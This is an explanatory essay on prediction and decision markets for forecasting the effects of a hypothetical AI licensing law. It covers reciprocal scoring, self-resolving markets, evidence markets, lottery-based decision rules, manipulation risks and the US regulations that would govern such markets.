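The price would depend on the panel's opinions, though, and nobody could prove those opinions wrong. If traders expected the panel to say that licensing prevents half of such events, the contract would cost 13.5 cents. If they expected it to say that licensing prevents none, the contract would cost 20.4 cents, which is the overall chance of harm. The design also assumes that the law never causes a harm event. Traders would still have to wait until 2032.

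### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Bets could settle on current opinions instead of opinions in 2032. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone predicts the other team's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the most. The organiser can pay them within days.

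The method needs no outcome, so the organiser can directly ask the causal question of what would happen if the government imposed the policy at once, with all else equal. The researchers compare this answer with a plain forecast of the outcome. In the licensing example, the answer is 17.6% and the plain forecast is 20.4%. The 2.8-point gap is smaller than the law's full effect of 4.4 points because the plain forecast already includes a 22% chance that Congress passes the law anyway. To measure the full difference, the researchers suggest a third question, asking what would happen if the government didn't act at once.

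Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could settle on a careless answer as easily as a careful one. Karger and colleagues describe three people estimating pandemic deaths over the next century, who win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever answer they share, nobody gains by changing it alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the modelling, the other two must do it too to win. This works only if everyone who does the modelling arrives at the same answer.

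In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, and each person made ten forecasts for 30 June on subjects such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third group's prizes went to random winners. The first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the full range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03).

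The superforecasters on the panel had their own prizes for accuracy, so the experiment shows that people can do well by predicting experts whose prizes depend on real events. A law that never passes has no effects to score forecasts against, so each team would only be predicting the other.

A second study came closer to this situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters spent two weeks predicting US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 possible policies, from a mask mandate to a $20 billion vaccine prize. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The policy that ranked highest in their combined forecasts was a package of mask measures and a three-week stay-at-home order, which was predicted to save over 40,000 lives that year.

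The organisers paid the teams to agree, so the agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts were right. The combined forecast for deaths in 2020 with no new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Later research supported the teams' low rankings for contact tracing and for banning large gatherings, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which were usually looser than the one in the study. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 participants admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true beliefs, although the average difference was only 15%.

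Reciprocal scoring may work worst on subjects where experts disagree. If the 2023 debate between AI sceptics and people worried about AI had used it, a worried forecaster who expected the other team to be mostly sceptics would have earned the most by giving the sceptics' far lower estimate instead of their own.

Forecasters may also have little reason to use private knowledge that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time, so a forecaster who has it should use it. But an AI company's employee may know something that nobody on the other team could find. Friends on opposite teams could also coordinate their answers, which organisers can discourage by keeping membership secret or using more than two teams.

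Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that scores for predicting other forecasters' answers are only a "silver standard". They would trust these scores where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real events. They also suggest pairing each slow question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get feedback in days instead of decades. A sponsor of a licensing market could first try this on questions that settle within a year, such as whether a bill gets a committee vote, and check whether the people who best predict each other also best predict Congress.

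### Markets that settle on their last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, put a similar idea into a market. Forecasters take turns changing a shared forecast, as under the LMSR, and after each turn a program ends the market with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the forecast from x to y receives

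b × [r × ln(y / x) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − y) / (1 − x))]

except that the last k forecasters get a flat fee instead.

If b is $10,000, the researcher who lowered the chance of harm from 0.298 to 0.20 would earn $248 if the last forecast were 0.20 and lose $271 if it returned to 0.298. The researcher would break even if the last forecast were just under 0.25. The chance that the law passes no longer reduces the reward, and the researcher gets the deposit back when the market ends, perhaps within weeks. As with reciprocal scoring, the market's operator could ask forecasters the causal question.

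The flat fee for the last k forecasters protects the market against bluffing. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 50% and a forecaster's private evidence points to either 49% or 99%. If it points to 49% and only one person, who knows very little, will forecast afterwards, an honest report scores about −0.693. A false report of 99% scores about −0.055, because the next person believes it and barely changes the forecast. Lying no longer raises the score if enough people with their own evidence forecast later and pull the forecast back.

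The researchers also derive an upper limit on how far a false report can shift the final forecast, on average:

¼ × ((1 − η) / η − η / (1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k

Here η is a lower limit on the probability of any piece of evidence, whichever answer is true, and δ measures how informative each person's evidence is. Suppose each forecaster has one hint that points to yes or no and is correct a certain share of the time. The formula then gives the number of later forecasters that is enough to keep the shift below one percentage point:

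| How often each hint is correct | Later forecasters |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |

Evidence about how licensing would affect accidents in 2030 is probably closer to the bottom of this table than the top. If hints were right 70% of the time and the sponsor wanted to pay an average of 40 people for their forecasts, the market would need about 85 participants and a 1/85 chance of ending after each turn. The 2012 election market attracted only a dozen people to its most similar question.

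The guarantee of honesty requires strong assumptions. Forecasters have to agree in advance on what each possible piece of evidence would mean, and their evidence has to be independent conditional on the true answer. Worried experts and sceptics often draw different conclusions from the same event. People who follow AI policy read many of the same reports, and AI forecasters learn from much the same text.

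Brown and McCormick add that traders must not care about the outcome and that forecasts must not affect it. An AI company that wanted to stop a licensing law would violate the first condition. They also note that the last forecaster has great power over everyone's pay, although the random ending keeps that person from knowing in time that they are last. They expect difficulties in a market open to everyone, because the organiser can't easily be sure that the last k forecasters have independent evidence. For example, one person could open several accounts.

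Even if the assumptions hold, honest reporting is only one possible equilibrium (a pattern in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone). If everyone expects the final forecast to be 50% whatever the evidence, each forecaster does best by reporting 50%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unlikely because everyone after the first forecaster would earn nothing. They also describe scoring each forecast against one made a fixed number of turns later, but forecasters could then alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited sums. They therefore prefer to score everyone against the same last forecast, which limits the sponsor's loss.

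According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), an ordinary market that settles at its own final price is a bubble with no fundamental value. The organisers of one market on whether scientific results would replicate settled it this way because the replications took too long. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time, but this is not evidence for the method, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results. Srinivasan and colleagues offer mathematical proofs, call for experiments, and note that earlier tests of related methods gave mixed results.

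### Sharing reasons as well as probabilities

People who see only each other's probabilities can also fail to combine what they know. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, give an example with three equally likely explanations, only one of which is true. One expert has ruled out the second explanation and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first a probability of 1/2. They stay at 1/2 if they assume they have ruled out the same explanation, and become certain of the first if they assume they have ruled out different ones. Under one set of intermediate beliefs, they settle at about 0.69. If they told each other which explanation they had ruled out, they would be certain.

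Osipov and Osipov therefore add a chat to a play-money market. When trading ends, a random draw picks the winning side, with each side's chance of winning equal to its final price, and the organiser can reward people in proportion to their play money. They argue that participants would share their evidence in the chat and trade as if the truth were going to settle the market. Traders who buy early have a reason to share evidence, since the price rises only if others become convinced. But they also have a reason to exaggerate, and the design relies on other participants to notice.

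### Evidence markets

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes an LMSR that pays directly for evidence, with b falling as good evidence accumulates. Suppose a useful study of licensing in the nuclear industry lowers b from $10,000 to $9,900. Under the scoring-rule version, a contributor who leaves the forecast at 0.298 earns $121 if harm occurs and $35 if it doesn't, or about $61 on average. The contributor can't lose money, and the same study would earn more in a market closer to 50%, where uncertainty is greater. The sponsor's maximum loss is no higher than in an ordinary LMSR with the starting b.

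The evidence can also settle the market. Trading stops after a set number of accepted pieces, each of which supports or contradicts each possible answer. The program then picks the winning answer at random, favouring the one with more support. A number called the temperature determines how strongly it does so. Suppose the question is whether licensing reduces harm, and 70 of 100 pieces support "yes" while the other 30 support "no":

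| Temperature | Chance that "yes" wins | Most that a trader with 10 pieces could shift the chance by withholding some |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 25 percentage points |
| 1 | 60% | 5 percentage points |

The last column comes from the researchers' upper limit on the gain from hiding inconvenient evidence. A high temperature keeps this gain small, but it also moves the draw closer to even odds. Honesty is therefore only approximately the best strategy when the evidence settles the market.

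An AI model would judge whether each piece is relevant, correct and new. Anyone who disagrees could bid for the right to challenge the decision, putting up money and a written argument, and would lose the money if the model did not change its decision. Hossain and colleagues admit that the model is a single point of failure. In a market on AI licensing, the model might also come from a company that the law would regulate.

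They mention judging the effectiveness of policies as a possible use, but their worked example compares language models. Each piece of evidence there is a test question, which a model answers correctly or incorrectly. A study of nuclear licensing rarely shows so clearly whether an AI policy would work, and under this rule ten weak studies would outweigh a strong one. The result would also be only a yes or no, without the size of the effect.

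Paying for evidence could be useful even if a sponsor left settlement to real events. In the market-maker version, the program pays contributors immediately. A sponsor could exempt that payment from refunds, so the person who submitted the nuclear study would keep about $61 even if Congress never passed a licensing law.

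## When officials act on the forecast

In the examples so far, traders bet on harm under a licensing law without affecting whether the law passes. Once officials act on the prices, traders can influence that decision, and they have a reason to push it towards the outcome in which their bets will count.

### Steering the decision

Suppose Congress has committed to choosing whichever option the market gives the lower chance of major harm. The market puts that chance at 17.6% with the licensing law and 22% without it. One trader agrees with the 17.6% estimate but has evidence that the chance without the law is really 30%.

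If the trader simply corrects the no-law price, Congress adopts the law, the market refunds the bet, and the trader earns nothing for useful evidence. The trader does better by also raising the price for the law to 31%, a number the trader knows to be false. With b at $10,000, the two strategies compare like this:

| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Price of harm without the law | raised to 30% | raised to 30% |
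| Price of harm with the law | left at 17.6% | raised to 31% |
| Congress's choice | the law | no law |
| Trader's average profit | $0 | $173 |
| True chance of major harm | 17.6% | 30% |

The lie costs nothing, because the market refunds the false bet when Congress rejects the law.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a version in which a company chooses between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. Saying so would lead the company to choose wind, and the expert would earn nothing because they hadn't changed the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar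 and the expert earns 2/9 of a point on average.

A liar would do best to trade just before the close, when others have little time to correct the price. In the licensing example, anyone who moved the false 31% back to 17.6% in time would earn $466 on average, because Congress would then adopt the law and the bets on it would stand. A sponsor can make the liar's timing harder by ending trading at a random moment.

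Lying is also much riskier when the market only advises, because officials may ignore the price and pass the law anyway, in which case the false bet counts. Suppose there is a 78% chance of no law if the trader is honest. The false price loses an average of $466 if the law passes, so lying pays only if it raises the chance of no law above 94%. Few forecasts have that much influence on Congress. A small exaggeration risks less money. Raising the price from 17.6% to 19% costs about $1.40 on average and earns $1.73 for each percentage point it takes off the law's chance of passing. Traders could therefore distort advisory prices, but probably only slightly. Brown and McCormick, who are designing a combinatorial LMSR for group decisions, have not decided whether their system should hand out money itself or only advise.

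### Dividing the payment by the chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showed in 2011 how to reward honesty even when the prices determine the decision. The decision-maker chooses by lottery and gives every option some chance. The market then divides each payment by the chance that the winning option had. Let d be an option's chance and s the average score a trader would earn on that option under an ordinary proper scoring rule:

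payment if the lottery picks the option = s / d

average payment = sum over options of d × (s / d) = sum over options of s

The chances cancel, so a trader gains nothing by changing them. This leaves one ordinary score for each option, and an honest report maximises every one. In the licensing example, a trader who sets the false price for the law now loses $466 on average, whatever happens to the odds, while the honest correction still earns $173. As with the ordinary LMSR, someone who trades repeatedly may still gain by bluffing.

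The lottery has to include every option. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same reward from any given report, so no payment rule can make both of them strictly prefer to report truthfully.

If an option has a 5% chance of being chosen, the market multiplies payments by 20. A sponsor who could otherwise lose at most $6,931 on a yes/no question that opens at 50% could then lose $138,629 if the option is chosen. The sponsor's average cost doesn't change, because that happens only one time in 20. Traders' possible losses also grow. The researcher who lowers the chance of harm given the law from 29.8% to 20% would need a deposit of about $79,800 instead of $3,988.

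Large chances are expensive in a different way, because the decision-maker chooses the worse option more often. The last column below assumes that the law really does cut the chance of major harm from 22% to 17.6%:

| Chance of choosing the worse option | Payments multiplied by | Sponsor's maximum loss in that branch | Added chance of major harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | $34,657 | 0.88 points |
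| 5% | 20 | $138,629 | 0.22 points |
| 1% | 100 | $693,147 | 0.04 points |

Chen and colleagues suggest setting the odds according to the sponsor's budget. The smallest chance the sponsor can afford to give an option is the most it could owe on that option, before any multiplying, divided by the budget. Suppose both prices open at 22% and close at 17.6% with the law and 30% without it. The largest payment without the law is $3,102 before multiplying, so a sponsor with $100,000 must give "no law" at least a 3.1% chance and can give the law up to 96.9%.

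*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns this scheme into contracts that people can buy. If the lottery has a 5% chance of picking an option, a contract on that option pays $20 instead of $1. Buyers can't lose more than they paid, but they get no refund if the lottery picks another option. The sponsor takes on more risk, because traders can buy any number of contracts on the option that the lottery later picks, so no reserve is certain to be enough. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on some of this risk.

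### Why a lottery removes confounding

In the invented example, Congress passes the law in 50% of futures with an early incident and 10% of the others. Now suppose it did this by lottery, with exactly those odds. The market would double bets on the law after an incident and multiply them by 10 otherwise. The two groups of futures would then count as follows:

after an early incident: 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.30

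with no early incident: 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.70

These are the overall chances of an incident and of no incident, so the fair price of harm given the law is the causal forecast of 17.6%. In an ordinary called-off bet, the fair price would be 29.8%.

This works even if nobody identifies the early incident as a confounder. Anything that affects the lottery can do so only through the odds, and the market corrects for the odds. A careful leadership could make a useless law look effective, but it would have no hidden influence on a random draw.

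Dynomight suggested a simpler version in 2022, in which a sponsor picks perhaps 5% of proposals at random, carries them out as written and settles the bets on them. The sponsor refunds all other bets and uses their prices to decide on the remaining proposals. Because the random choice doesn't depend on prices, traders can't influence which bets settle, which also removes their reason to bet dishonestly.

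### What a government could decide by lottery

Chen and colleagues concede that it is hard to believe anyone would go through with the lottery. Their example is a manager who uses a market to choose between two software developers and must sometimes hire the slower one. Congress would find it harder to reject a licensing law because of a draw after a market had shown that the law would prevent deaths. It could also repeal the result the following week, and traders who expected that would not trust the odds. A treaty also needs every country to agree, so no single government could offer a real chance of adoption.

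Regulators could use lotteries for smaller decisions:

- **Audits:** an agency that can audit only 10 of 40 models a year could draw them at random.
- **Licence reviews:** an agency with a backlog has to review applications in some order, and could choose the order at random.
- **Pilot schemes:** a new testing rule could start with a random half of the models above a compute threshold.

Lotteries are easiest to defend when something is scarce. In 2008 Oregon used one to allocate places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, because it couldn't afford to cover everyone who applied. An agency with too few auditors could similarly justify choosing which companies to audit by lottery, but scarcity wouldn't justify a lottery for a licensing law that could apply to every company at once.

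A market could give unbiased forecasts about audits even with only six companies, because the fair price depends on the odds and not on the number of draws. Checking those forecasts afterwards would take many more companies.

The bigger limitation is that these lotteries can be used only for narrower questions. A market could forecast how an audit changes the chance that a model causes a reportable incident in its first year. It couldn't use that lottery to forecast H, because one audit would hardly affect H. A company that might be audited could also become more careful with all its models, in which case the difference between audited and unaudited models would understate the programme's benefit.

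### Honest advice without a lottery

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a sponsor who always follows an expert's advice can reward the expert for revealing the best option and how good that option is on average, but not for revealing anything else about its consequences.

A financial stake in the outcome gives an expert adviser a reason to recommend the policy they expect to work better. Suppose an adviser holds a contract that pays $1,000 if no major harm occurs. If they put the chance of harm at 17.6% with the law and 30% without it, the contract is worth $824 to them with the law and $700 without it, so they recommend the law. If the adviser can buy more of these contracts at gradually rising prices, the price at which they stop buying shows their estimate of the chance of harm.

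Paying the adviser for accurate forecasts instead would distort the recommendation, because the adviser would favor the option with the most predictable result, even if that result was a disaster.

With several experts, the market must prevent anyone from profiting when things go badly. A sponsor who fears headlines about betting on deaths would like this restriction. But people who expect the chosen policy to fail could only decline to buy, and the sponsor couldn't pay people according to how much they improved the forecast, as the LMSR does.

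Bets can also settle on something other than the outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest that the decision-maker hold back a piece of evidence and ask traders to forecast it. For example, a regulator could commission a confidential trial of whether licence reviewers can spot dangerous models, and let people bet on the result. The bets would settle on the trial whatever the regulator then decided, and would not have to wait until 2032 to settle.

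In simulations where each piece of evidence was right two-thirds of the time, software agents learned to do about as well as an ideal forecaster who had seen all the evidence. The method works only if the trial's errors are independent of the traders' errors and nobody colludes. A decision-maker with no evidence of its own could get some from an adviser who has a stake in the result, but would have to keep that adviser out of the market.

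*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) removes forecasters' incentive to steer the decision by making them compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. The decision-maker takes the most favourable forecast for each option, then picks the best option. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy when there are two or more forecasters. But the forecasters as a group earn nothing, so the sponsor would need another way to pay them for their time. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats all these methods as interchangeable ways of keeping advice from affecting what determines the adviser's score.

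Officials might want to see a market's track record before they trust it over their own judgement. A track record is also hard to establish, because only the results of the options officials choose become visible. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. A scoring test can identify which side is better informed in the long run if both choose at the same time, but no such test works in general if one side responds to the other. A government that wants to pass the test also has a reason to choose badly. With two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare, and officials could get half by tossing a coin.

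### AI companies as manipulators

These results assume that traders care only about their bets. A licensing law could cost an AI company many millions of dollars, so the company might be willing to lose money in the market to stop it. With b at $10,000, the company could raise the price of harm given the law from 17.6% to 31% with a deposit of only $1,775, and it would lose an average of $466 if the law passed.

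Hanson has long argued that manipulators subsidise other traders. The company's expected $466 loss is the expected profit of whoever moves the price back, and the prospect of that profit attracts informed traders. A market with a known manipulator could therefore be more accurate than one without.

The argument is weaker for a market on rare disasters. Someone who moves the price back from 31% to 17.6% has to deposit $5,661, over three times as much as the manipulator, because betting against an unlikely event means risking a lot to win a little. If the law passes, the deposit stays in the market until H settles. A company that made the trade three times would lose about $1,400 on average, but traders would need almost $17,000 to reverse all three trades, so a dozen people with $1,000 each couldn't do it.

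Traders must also recognise the manipulation. An AI company probably knows more than anyone else about the dangers of its models, so other traders could wrongly think its bets reflect inside information and fail to correct the price.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision. The sponsor compensates them for any loss from an unwelcome decision, so they have no reason to mislead. This could work for a consultant with a modest interest in the outcome, but few sponsors could compensate a large AI company for its losses under a licensing law.

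Laboratory experiments on manipulation in ordinary prediction markets have had mixed results. In one that Hanson and two colleagues published in 2006, traders with an incentive to distort the price failed to make it less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the attempted manipulation. In later work, manipulators with plenty of money misled people who relied on the prices.

Markets that determine decisions have had much less testing. *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) found only two earlier experiments on them, one of which studied manipulation using workers recruited online. ElKashef gave participants private clues about the contents of two urns and let them trade. Final prices reflected the clues, and how well the market combined them depended on whether the decision rule rewarded honesty. This is encouraging evidence that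 the basic mechanism works, but no participant had millions of dollars at stake in the decision.

### Attacks on blockchain decision markets

Some blockchain organisations already let markets decide how to spend their funds. Each has a token, which works much like a company share. Traders set two prices for the token, one if a proposal passes and one if it fails. The proposal goes ahead if the "pass" price is high enough above the "fail" price.

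*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes five ways to abuse this system. Its examples assume that the "pass" price must be at least 2% higher:

| Attack | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Buying approval | Someone requests $1 million for unneeded consulting. Holding the "pass" price at $1.02 when the token is worth $0.98 costs 4 cents per token. If opponents sell 10 million tokens, the attack costs $400,000. |
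| Working only if opposed | Someone requests $300,000 for work that costs $180,000. If propping up the price costs only $120,000, they do that and skip the work. |
| Waiting for good news | A $600,000 campaign has a 20% chance of being worth $1.2 million and is otherwise worth $100,000. It loses $280,000 on average, but passes because approval is more likely after good news. |
| Staying vague | A sceptic who sees a 40% chance that the hidden details are good expects to lose $8,400 by betting against the proposal, and stays out. |
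| Making threats | A supplier wants $500,000 for a service worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw support. This lowers the "fail" price from $1.00 to $0.965, and the proposal passes. |

The last attack would carry over most easily to AI policy. Suppose a company credibly threatened to move its riskiest training runs to a country with no safety rules if Congress passed the licensing law. Traders would correctly raise their estimate of the chance of harm under the law, and a legislature that followed the price would reward the threat by rejecting the law. Refusing to give in to threats might be the better policy over many decisions, but a market that compares two options at a time can't measure that benefit.

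The post recommends better contracts, markets that let outsiders bet against a proposal, and random decisions to counter attackers who wait for good news. But it concludes that someone must still screen out vague or threatening proposals. The organisation would have to trust these gatekeepers, because they could let their own bad proposals through and block their rivals' proposals.

One respondent considers the danger more theoretical than practical. If the market approved one payment for useless work, the respondent argues, traders would expect more such payments and lower the token's price by much more than the payment. The respondent would discount one organisation's token by 5–10% for a proposal that cost it only 1–2%. The post's author answers that approval might only reveal that an organisation was already easy to exploit, in which case the price drop would be another example of selection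 bias.

An AI policy market would have gatekeepers from the start, because committees choose which bills advance and the market's sponsor words the questions. The post's conclusion is therefore a stronger objection to replacing legislators with a market than to using one to advise them.

### Insiders and US law

Employees of AI companies know about unreleased models, failed safety tests and near misses. Their trades could make prices more accurate, which is why Hanson wants to let insiders take part. But an employee who has bet that an incident will happen has less reason to prevent it, and US law limits how insiders can trade with real money.

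The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts under the Commodity Exchange Act. Its Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud, which can include trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever provided it. An engineer who read a secret safety report and then bet on H would probably break the rule, as well as their employment contract. But a company can generally trade on what it knows about its own business, as a farmer can trade on knowledge of a coming harvest. The law also forbids manipulating prices, but it would be hard to prove that a company didn't believe in its bets. The rules may therefore be better at keeping out employees who would improve the forecast than at keeping out a company that wants to distort it.

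The Act also forbids federal employees, members of Congress and congressional staff from using nonpublic information from their jobs for personal gain in these markets. This blocks Hanson's remedy of letting congressional staff trade.

US rules could block the contracts. The CFTC can ban event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal acts if it finds them contrary to the public interest, and H could come true through a terrorist attack or a criminal hack. Exchanges may also list only contracts that aren't readily susceptible to manipulation, which is hard to show for a question with few traders. These rules could change. In early 2026 the CFTC withdrew a 2024 proposal to ban contracts on elections and sport, and said it would write new rules.

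Academic markets have a small exception. The Iowa Electronic Markets operate under letters in which CFTC staff agreed not to take action against them, and they limit each account to $500. The researcher's bet on harm under the licensing law needs a deposit of $3,988, which would exceed that limit.

A sponsor could avoid most of these rules by using play money and offering prizes, as SciCast did. AI companies could also run the internal markets that Abaluck proposes and let employees use confidential information in them. Each company would then control who saw its prices, so a regulator would need a legal right to see them.
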